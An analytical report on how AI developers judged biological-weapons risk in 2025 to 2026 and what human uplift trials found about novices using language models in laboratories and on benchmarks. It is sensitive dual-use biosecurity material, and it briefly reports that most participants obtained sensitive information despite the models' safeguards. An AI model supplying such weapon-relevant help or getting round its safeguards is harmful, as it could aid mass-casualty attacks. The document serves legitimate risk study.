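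In June, OpenAI told the public to expect a similar step. It wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in laboratory studies of novices but was "preparing and implementing mitigations now", before it had their results. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach the High level (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological weapons development*, 2025).

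OpenAI first treated a system as having High capability in biology on 17 July 2025. The system, ChatGPT Agent, combined deep research with a browser it could operate and a terminal for running code, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI chose this classification although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, described this as a precautionary approach to a risk that OpenAI believed was there. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same classification in August.

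Google's announcement was the most limited. Its safety framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability, so that the company has time to respond before a model reaches that level. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model may therefore have been close to the dangerous level, but Google had not concluded that it had reached that level.

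### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic published the most evidence. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI compared developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025). They counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Google reported even less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

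The evaluation closest to a real uplift study was a planning trial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two outside firms, who had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access. The other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, so refusals could not hide the model's capabilities the way they had in RAND's 2023 exercise. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

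Anthropic had run the same kind of trial on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once with outside participants and once with its own employees.

| Model | Average score without a model | Average score with the model | Ratio | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (outside participants) | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 | Sufficiently far from ASL-3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (employees) | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 | Sufficiently far from ASL-3 |
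| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | Does not meet ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | Unable to rule out ASL-3 |

These ratios compare average scores, not the shares of people who succeeded. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial, with or without a model, made at least one critical error, so nobody met the stricter standard of a workable plan.

Anthropic interpreted the ratios using two limits from its analysis of how attacks might happen. An uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The company derived these limits for real-world attacks and applied similar ones to written plans as a precaution, although it considers written plans "substantially weaker proxies". Ho and Berg found the upper limit confusing because five times a control score of 25% is 125%, and Anthropic had not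 said whether scores could exceed 100%.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. The size of the trial supports that caution. If the ± figures in the table are standard deviations and each group had nine people, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are margins of error, the interval is wider. In either case, the trial did not exclude a ratio above 2.8.

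The grading was another source of uncertainty. Deloitte later revised its rubric, which lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift from about 2.1 to 1.53. That change was larger than the gap between Opus 4 and the limit. It also makes the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 look larger, since the fair comparison is 1.53 with Opus 4's 2.53.

### Other tests of the models

Anthropic's remaining tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. The most worrying came from two long virology exercises in which the model, working alone, designed each stage of a process and wrote the laboratory instructions. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 ability and one above 80% would point towards it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one exercise and 72% on the other, compared with 55% and 64% for Sonnet 4. Outside specialists who questioned Opus 4 for three days saw substantially increased risk in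 parts of the process, though they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. According to Anthropic's longer report on ASL-3, some of its outside testers thought Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

Other scores hardly changed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. On questions about creative but harmless biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41%, a difference within the margin of error.

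The most widely quoted number of 2025 came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Its developers reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties, where the experts averaged 22.1%. That result cannot explain the timing of Anthropic's decision, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert average in February, when Anthropic judged that ASL-2 was enough. By May, Anthropic regarded the test as saturated, meaning it no longer helped distinguish the company's models.

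OpenAI's tests of deep research were mixed in the same way. The model beat the average human baseline on a multiple-choice version of the virology questions, but so did every other model OpenAI tested, including the older GPT-4o. On written questions about finding the error in a laboratory procedure, it scored at most 28%, while the median for 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, it scored 72%, below the expert consensus score of 80%. OpenAI said such scores are probably lower bounds, since better elicitation could raise them.

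Almost no evidence came from real laboratories. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) disclosed a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no sign of uplift, but everyone, even those without Claude, did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge might be a weaker barrier than many specialists believed. With only eight people and simple tasks, the pilot is weak evidence both for that conclusion and for the absence of uplift. By September, when the piece was published, the company was helping to fund a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

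Ho and Berg concluded that these tests together did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible but could not settle whether it was real. They also noted that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since finding a risk slows their releases. An announcement that goes against that incentive deserves some weight, but outsiders still have to take most of the details on trust.

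### RAND's two conclusions

RAND's 2023 exercise found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model. But at the end of 2025, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's view that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". Brent and McKelvey held long conversations with three models about a demanding virology task and judged the models' instructions accurate, but they did not test people.

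They also argued that people can put much tacit knowledge into words, and that a model can then pass it on. Many safety tests assume instead that tacit knowledge protects the public because a novice cannot learn it from text. The Norwegian extremist in their case study completed a series of complex steps with no one to teach him the chemistry he needed. They concluded that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

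Mouton and colleagues had measured whether a model improved people's plans, while Brent and McKelvey judged whether a model's answers were correct. Both findings can be true, because a model may be able to give correct instructions that a novice fails to ask for, misunderstands or cannot carry out. Brent and McKelvey knew enough to recognise a good answer and to press for more when they got a bad one, but a novice might not. Their case is therefore strongest as a criticism of how confidently developers had dismissed the risk, and much weaker as evidence of how often an untrained person would succeed.

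Brent and McKelvey used Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024. They reached the opposite conclusion from Anthropic about the Claude model, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. If Brent and McKelvey are right, models had become dangerous before the developers changed their judgment, and the change in 2025 was in the developers' willingness to act.

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a panel of experts with the backing of about 30 governments, also changed between editions. In January 2025, in a passage that Anthropic quoted in its ASL-3 report, the panel wrote that AI was "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development". In the 2026 edition, it added that several companies had strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop such weapons. This addition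 describes the companies' decisions, so it should not count as separate evidence that they were correct.

### Did the models improve?

Developers may have changed their judgment because the models had improved enough to become a concern, or because the developers had begun to require proof that a model was safe rather than proof that it was dangerous.

The best evidence that the models had improved is that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, put both through the same tests under the same policy, and left only Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. If Anthropic had simply become more cautious, it would have had little reason to treat them differently. People using Opus 4 scored 21 points higher on the planning task than people using Sonnet 4, although Anthropic had tested an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. The rise from 1.53 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53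 with Opus 4, under the same rubric, and the long virology exercises also suggest improvement.

Anthropic made a broader claim in September, when it contrasted its planning trials with RAND's null result from 2023. It called its results "an important update" and wrote that models were "substantially better in mid-2025 than they were in late-2023". The models were certainly better, but the two studies can't show how much of the difference in results came from that improvement. Anthropic removed the models' safeguards and gave participants two days, while RAND gave them seven weeks, and the studies used different graders and marking schemes. People using a 2023 model without safeguards might have done better in Anthropic's trial than RAND's teams did with their models, but nobody has run that comparison.

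Progress was uneven from one release to the next. In Anthropic's February trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the preceding version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Performance jumped with Opus 4, a larger model, but the evidence for that jump comes from two groups of about nine people.

### Did the burden of proof move?

The developers' wording suggests that their standard of evidence changed. In 2024, people usually asked whether a study had found a significant increase in risk, and if it hadn't, they tended to conclude that the model was safe. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't show that the model was safely below the threshold. These two approaches lead to opposite decisions when a study is small and inconclusive.

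There is also evidence that Anthropic made its decision before the results were complete. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next flagship model stronger protections whether or not tests had shown a need for them. In its ASL-3 report, it said it wanted the protections ready before they might be needed and wanted to start learning from their use. The decision was probably easier because Anthropic had recently developed the monitoring models and found that they added only a moderate amount to running costs.

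Anthropic's rule for when a model needs stronger safeguards predates Opus 4. The policy requires them if a model reaches a threshold, and also if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore already had to show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold when it assessed that model in February. Both system cards used the same limits, 2.8 and 5, and the same comparison with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023. Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic could not show to be far enough below the threshold. The rule had attracted little attention while models were weak and the company could meet it easily.

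The rule left room for discretion because it set no number for "sufficiently far". Anthropic judged a ratio of 2.1 to be far enough from 2.8 in February, but decided in May that 2.53 was not. The February scores were more scattered than those for Opus 4, so Anthropic could have hesitated on statistical grounds then too. Anthropic divides its tests into those that can rule a danger out and those that can rule it in, and says the second kind is much harder to run because it usually needs human trials. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it concentrated on ruling danger out. That was a sensible use of limited time before a release, but it meant the tests could not establish that Opus 4 was dangerous, only that they had failed to rule danger out.

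OpenAI's standard seems to have changed more. In February, it rated deep research Medium based on its test results, although it expected models to reach High soon. In April, it replaced its safety framework, and in July it classified ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence. ChatGPT Agent was also more capable than deep research and had more tools, so better models were part of the reason here too. OpenAI did not publish a human trial comparing the two products, so it is impossible to say how much the better models contributed.

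Better models explain most of Anthropic's change, because the rule was already in place and Sonnet 4 passed it. OpenAI's change requires both explanations. Neither company's documents support the stronger claim, common in news coverage, that testing had shown these models could enable a novice to obtain a biological weapon.

Asking developers to rule out danger is the better policy when an error could kill many people, but a developer that runs few or poor tests won't be able to rule it out either. It will then announce the same thing as a developer whose thorough tests found something alarming, and readers can only tell the two apart if the developers publish their tests. How well the rule works also depends on what the developer does afterwards. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.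 In September 2025, it still applied them only to the Opus 4 family.

### Where the thresholds stood in late 2026

Anthropic has since replaced the old threshold with two that concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-1 is close to what ASL-3 covered for Opus 4. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

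Anthropic's wording about the lower threshold has become firmer. In June 2026, it wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 took the same position in July. On 1 September, it wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". This was a positive judgment, whereas in May 2025 Anthropic had only been unable to rule out such capabilities. Later in September, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 too.

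The uncertainty is now about the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

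Anthropic restricted access before it had a clear answer. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 launched "with almost all biology queries blocked" because the same abilities can serve both legitimate research and weapons programmes. Access was still divided in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but the public gets Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

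The judgment that a model falls short of CB-2 is also harder to keep up to date. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, found that this judgment rests mostly on evaluations that people have to run, not automated tests. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months, and each needed a new judgment.

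## What did human trials of the 2025 models find?

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards in mid-2025 with almost no evidence from real laboratories. Better evidence came the following winter, but the results were hard to reconcile. Novices with access to the leading models of mid-2025 were no more likely to complete a demanding series of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. But when novices answered biology questions on a computer, those with access to largely the same models were several times as accurate as those without.

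### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 volunteers to a model arm of 77 people or a control arm of 76. Volunteers counted as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many of them knew some biology despite being new to the laboratory. Both arms also scored above average on a test of non-verbal reasoning, with means of about 115 against a population average of 100.

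The tasks modelled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants first did a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The core sequence had three tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus in cells (virus production). A last task, RNA quantification, was to measure genetic material.

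Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but they could not message anyone or post on forums, and staff gave no technical help. People in the model arm could also use that summer's leading models, all without safety classifiers.

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
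|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome. Four people in the model arm and five in the control arm completed them. The interval for the risk ratio is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this, and two more completions in the model arm would have put that arm ahead.

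The model arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among everyone assigned. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the p-value fell to 0.025. That result needs some caution because leaving out people who dropped out weakens random assignment's protection against bias, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

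Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture faster, in a median of 31 days compared with 45 in the control arm, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The models therefore probably helped with this task, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. More than half of the control arm succeeded with neither a teacher nor AI, even though specialists have often assumed that people learn this kind of work only from a mentor.

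The researchers changed one standard after the sessions ended. They lowered the requirement for virus production because they had supplied too little material for participants to meet the original one. They did not yet know who was in which arm, so they could not have made the change to favour either.

### Why the trial was underpowered

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the core sequence, based on pilot work. About 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power. The actual rates were far lower in both arms, leaving only nine completions to compare.

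The molecular cloning results differed most from what the researchers expected. They had expected 58.5% of the control arm and 85.5% of the model arm to succeed, the largest gain they assumed for any core task, but fewer than one person in five succeeded in either arm, and the model arm did slightly worse. They had also expected 53% of the control arm to succeed at cell culture, which was almost exactly right.

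Cloning also explains why the model arm led on other tasks but not on the primary outcome. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without. But only four of the fourteen had also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine.

So few people finished that the trial was likely to detect only a very large effect. It had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in the control arm, a trial using the same one-sided test would need roughly 250 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and roughly 1,300 per arm for the same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase. Repeating the trial at the same size would therefore reveal little about modest uplift. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, to estimate success rates better, or longer trials, to let more people finish.

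### What the pooled estimate adds

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to combine the results of all five tasks. A Bayesian model starts from assumptions about the effect, in this case loose ones, and updates them with the data. The version they preferred is hierarchical, so it treats the tasks as related and pulls the estimate for each one towards the average of them all, most strongly where there is little data. It also allows for some people being better than others at all the tasks.

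In the statistical model, access to AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by an estimated 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that interval and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

For the core sequence, the pooled estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio was 0.79. Four completions with AI against five without is very weak evidence, so the pooled estimate depends mostly on the other tasks, where people with AI did better. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but less so if cloning was different, as the participants' conversations suggest.

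Hong and colleagues tried four versions of their statistical model, and all four gave similar pooled estimates. They chose the version that best predicted data held back from it, although one that estimated each task's effect separately scored almost as well. But they planned none of this in advance, and all four versions used data from the same 153 people, so the 1.4-fold figure is best treated as a hypothesis for a later trial to test.

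Hong and colleagues take the upper limit of 2.62 to mean that larger effects are unlikely, but only for an average task in this mix, which includes easy ones. In cell culture, 55.3% of the control arm succeeded, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. Harder tasks allow larger ratios, and the separate intervals for virus production and RNA quantification reach 3.3 and 4.4.

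The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps to measure partial progress. The model arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. This evidence is limited because anyone who reaches a late step has passed all the earlier ones, and a few capable people can therefore produce a lead at many steps. A second analysis avoided this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

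Some of that progress was only starting a task or requesting materials. It could still matter because people with more than eight weeks might turn partial progress into success, though the trial cannot show how many would.

### How the novices used the models

People in the model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The models could examine photographs of their cells or equipment, but 40% of these people never uploaded a picture. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

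Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between the models' high benchmark scores and these results. Benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also have lacked the skill to use the models well, despite a four-hour course. The researchers add that video may teach physical technique better than text. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter users, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that people just needed to use the models more, because those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

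The models' errors were also part of the problem. In cloning, the models often recommended the wrong materials and produced incorrect DNA sequences. The model arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but was no better at requesting the correct ones. A later analysis of the transcripts, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), also found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

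How long the result will remain valid depends on these explanations. Better models could correct bad advice about DNA sequences, but they might do little for someone who needs to see a technique demonstrated.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one process. Completing all three core tasks would therefore not show that someone could build a virus alone. But participants could not study at home, consult anyone or continue past eight weeks.

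### The pilot at Los Alamos

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues was much smaller and used an older model, o1. Ten employees of the national laboratory, none with laboratory experience, had about three days to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with the model completed the work on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After second attempts, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without.

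Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If four of the ten people would have succeeded on the first attempt with or without the model, a random split would put at least three of them in the model group about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the later successes were not entirely the participants' own.

The results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but they are also consistent with no uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory was less careful when it wrote that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The researchers' observations during the pilot were more useful than these results. Some participants found o1's answers so long that reading them slowed the work down.

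The researchers concluded that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI, because people vary too much for formal statistical tests to make sense. Such descriptions can explain why a model helps or fails, as the conversations about cloning did in the larger trial, but safety decisions also depend on how much the model helps, which descriptions cannot show.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

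Zhang and colleagues studied 57 people in two groups. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between using the models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one coding or long design task, with or without models.

Novices with models did much better than those without: the share of their answers that were right was just over 17%, compared with about 5%, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each condition.

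Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists had scored 22.2%. On a similar set of questions about working with human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with models, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on questions about molecular biology techniques, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

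The comparison with experts was uneven, however, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these benchmarks. The results show that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore an expert with little time, which is less remarkable than it first appears. The time limits do not affect the main comparison, because novices had the same limits with and without models.

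Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the models too little. That may be true for these questions, but in the laboratory trial, novices who trusted the models more would also have followed more of the models' mistakes about cloning.

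Novices with models did outscore the best model alone, by 27.8% to 21.1%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. This is weak evidence that people added something the models lacked, because the study used only 18 of these questions, with one participant per question, and some participants discovered that the questions were available online.

Models made no significant difference on a long virology design task, in which people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. For this task only, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper it was based on. They suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the key source. If so, part of the gain on the other tasks came from finding information quickly. But only about 15 people did this task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the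 instructions.

The study's main weakness is its small first group of ten people. Each person worked under both conditions, which makes a small sample more informative by comparing participants with themselves, but ten people still represent novices poorly. Some participants also had experience testing models or writing prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The figure includes everyone whose written comments gave no sign of such difficulty. Some may have had trouble and not mentioned it, so the true share could be lower.

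### Similar models, different answers

The laboratory trial and the computer-based study shared several models, but their results differed greatly. In the computer-based study, by Zhang and colleagues, the odds ratio was 4.16. In the laboratory trial, it was about 1.8 for cell culture and 0.8 for the core sequence.

The age of the models cannot explain much of that gap. The choice of task and setting can change a result as much as a new generation of models can, so comparisons between studies from different years can be misleading. Comparing RAND's null result from 2023 with the computer-based study seems to show that models became far more helpful in two years, while comparing it with the laboratory trial seems to show that little changed.

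*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay comparing the two studies, argues that they measured different things. It also argues that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones, which fits the overall results.

But among the individual laboratory tasks, the models helped most clearly with cell culture, which depends heavily on physical technique. They failed most clearly in cloning, where participants needed help with the largely intellectual work of analysing sequences and choosing materials. The difference between knowledge questions and laboratory work may have less to do with whether the work is physical than with the consequences of a mistake, since a wrong choice of materials can ruin everything that follows, while a wrong answer on a benchmark loses one mark.

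*From Protocol to Pipette* proposes testing a third situation, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the physical barriers. The scenario deserves a trial, but the cloning results suggest that success would not have been easy in mid-2025, because an incorrect design would have failed even if a robot had followed it perfectly.

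The studies also differed in their participants, the time allowed, and how they defined success. Nobody gave the same novices both kinds of task, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap came from physical work itself. The trial by Hong and colleagues directly measured what an untrained person could do in a laboratory in mid-2025, so it is the better evidence on that question. The computer-based study is better evidence that specialist knowledge had become much easier to get.

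### Whether novices are the right people to test

A more basic objection is that both studies tested novices rather than people with some training. Someone with partial training knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may need help with only one or two missing skills, so they should benefit from improving models earlier than a novice would. If so, by the time trials with novices show clear uplift, models may have been helping more dangerous users for years.

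Two past cases give the objection some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

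The best reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would probably contain none. Even a small chance of success for each novice could then add up to more risk than a large chance for each expert. This calculation assumes that training is unrelated to intent or persistence, which may be wrong, and it leaves out the many people with some training but no doctorate.

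The trials of 2025 models do not show how much the models help people with biology training. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from the models in cell culture, but all the participants were novices, so their experience varied little. A trial of experts would be harder to design because experts can range from recent graduates to virologists with twenty years' experience. Having each expert do matched tasks with and without a model, as the ten novices did on a computer, would reduce that problem. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students. Until someone does so, the laboratory trial's null result is not a reason to be reassured about people who already have some training.

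## Would the 2025 laboratory trial come out differently with 2026 models?

Active Site's trial found no significant difference between novices with models and novices with only the internet. Some thought this confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply. If they are right, the result should hold for several more model generations. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough, in which case the result may already be out of date.

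In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published evidence on which explanation fits. They used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants had done and when, and read the conversations with the models. They began with molecular cloning, the only task in which the model arm did slightly worse than the control arm.

### What participants requested and what they used

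The first step of the cloning task required no laboratory skill. Participants had to pick the right DNA components from a list and choose a suitable method for joining them. Rodriguez and colleagues studied this step because a mistake in it made success impossible, a model should get it right if the user provides enough information, and the participants' notebooks made the outcome easy to check.

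Hong and colleagues recorded whether each person *requested* the correct components. Of the 77 people in the model arm, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests were coded as correct. Of those 56 people, 12 completed the task and 44 failed. On those figures, choosing components was easy and hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several components, only a few of which were correct. Someone who couldn't decide and asked for most of the list would have counted as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the notebooks to re-code people by what they used in their last attempt, before they gave up or ran out of time.

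| Stage of the cloning task (model arm) | People who reached it | People lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right components | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

Forty-eight people requested materials and did not succeed. The re-coding raises the number of these failures attributed to a wrong choice from 4 (8%) to 31 (65%).

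The components people used are a better measure than the ones they requested, but this measure is also biased. Someone who used the right components early on, failed because of poor technique and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly. The notebooks also don't show why people chose as they did, and a participant may have misread or ignored good advice. The conversations provide part of this missing information, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models' advice was frequently wrong.

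The re-coding also weakens a result that favoured the models. The model arm led on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, including requesting the correct materials for cloning. Its lead on that step means less if so many of the people who passed it went on to use the wrong materials.

### If everyone had chosen correctly

Of the 29 people who used a workable combination and method, 12 (41%) succeeded. Under the original coding, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded after a correct request. Novices who started from a correct choice therefore succeeded at the hands-on work about twice as often as the trial had seemed to show.

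Bad advice could have hidden a real effect in the trial. As a rough estimate, suppose that all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, then succeeded at the same 41% rate. About 25 of the 77 would have completed the task (32%), compared with the 12 who did (16%). The control arm's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.8. The one-sided p-value would have been about 0.04, just low enough for the trial to report a significant benefit in cloning.

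The estimate is probably too high. The people who chose correctly despite unreliable advice may have been more careful or more able than the rest, which would also have helped them at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway, and write only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%. If the other 31 people had succeeded half as often as the 29, the total would have been about 18 of 77 (24%) and the risk ratio about 1.3, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from chance. The 41% is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people. Its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%, which would put the total between 15 and 36 successes.

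The estimate could be too low for two reasons. Some of the 29 may have found the right combination only near the end, with little time left to practise, and good advice in the first week would have allowed more attempts. Better models might also have helped some of the 17 people who never requested any materials. We can't measure either effect from the counts, and I don't expect them to cancel the first problem exactly.

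Bad advice can explain why the models added nothing at a step where they should have been most useful, but it can't explain why so few people succeeded overall. The 76 people in the control arm had no chatbot, and only 14 of them completed the task.

### Newer models and poor prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the advice of mid-2025 models with that of 2026 models. They found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice and no longer made several of the mistakes that had hindered participants most. In their example, a 2025 model recommends the wrong components and method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

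The older models also handled low-quality prompts much worse, and this difference may matter as much as the gain in accuracy. A novice might ask which items on the list to use, but paste in only part of the list and not describe the goal properly. A weaker model may respond with a confident guess, while a stronger one may infer what the novice meant or request the missing information. If newer models handle vague questions better, the gap between their benchmark scores and what novices achieve with them should narrow.

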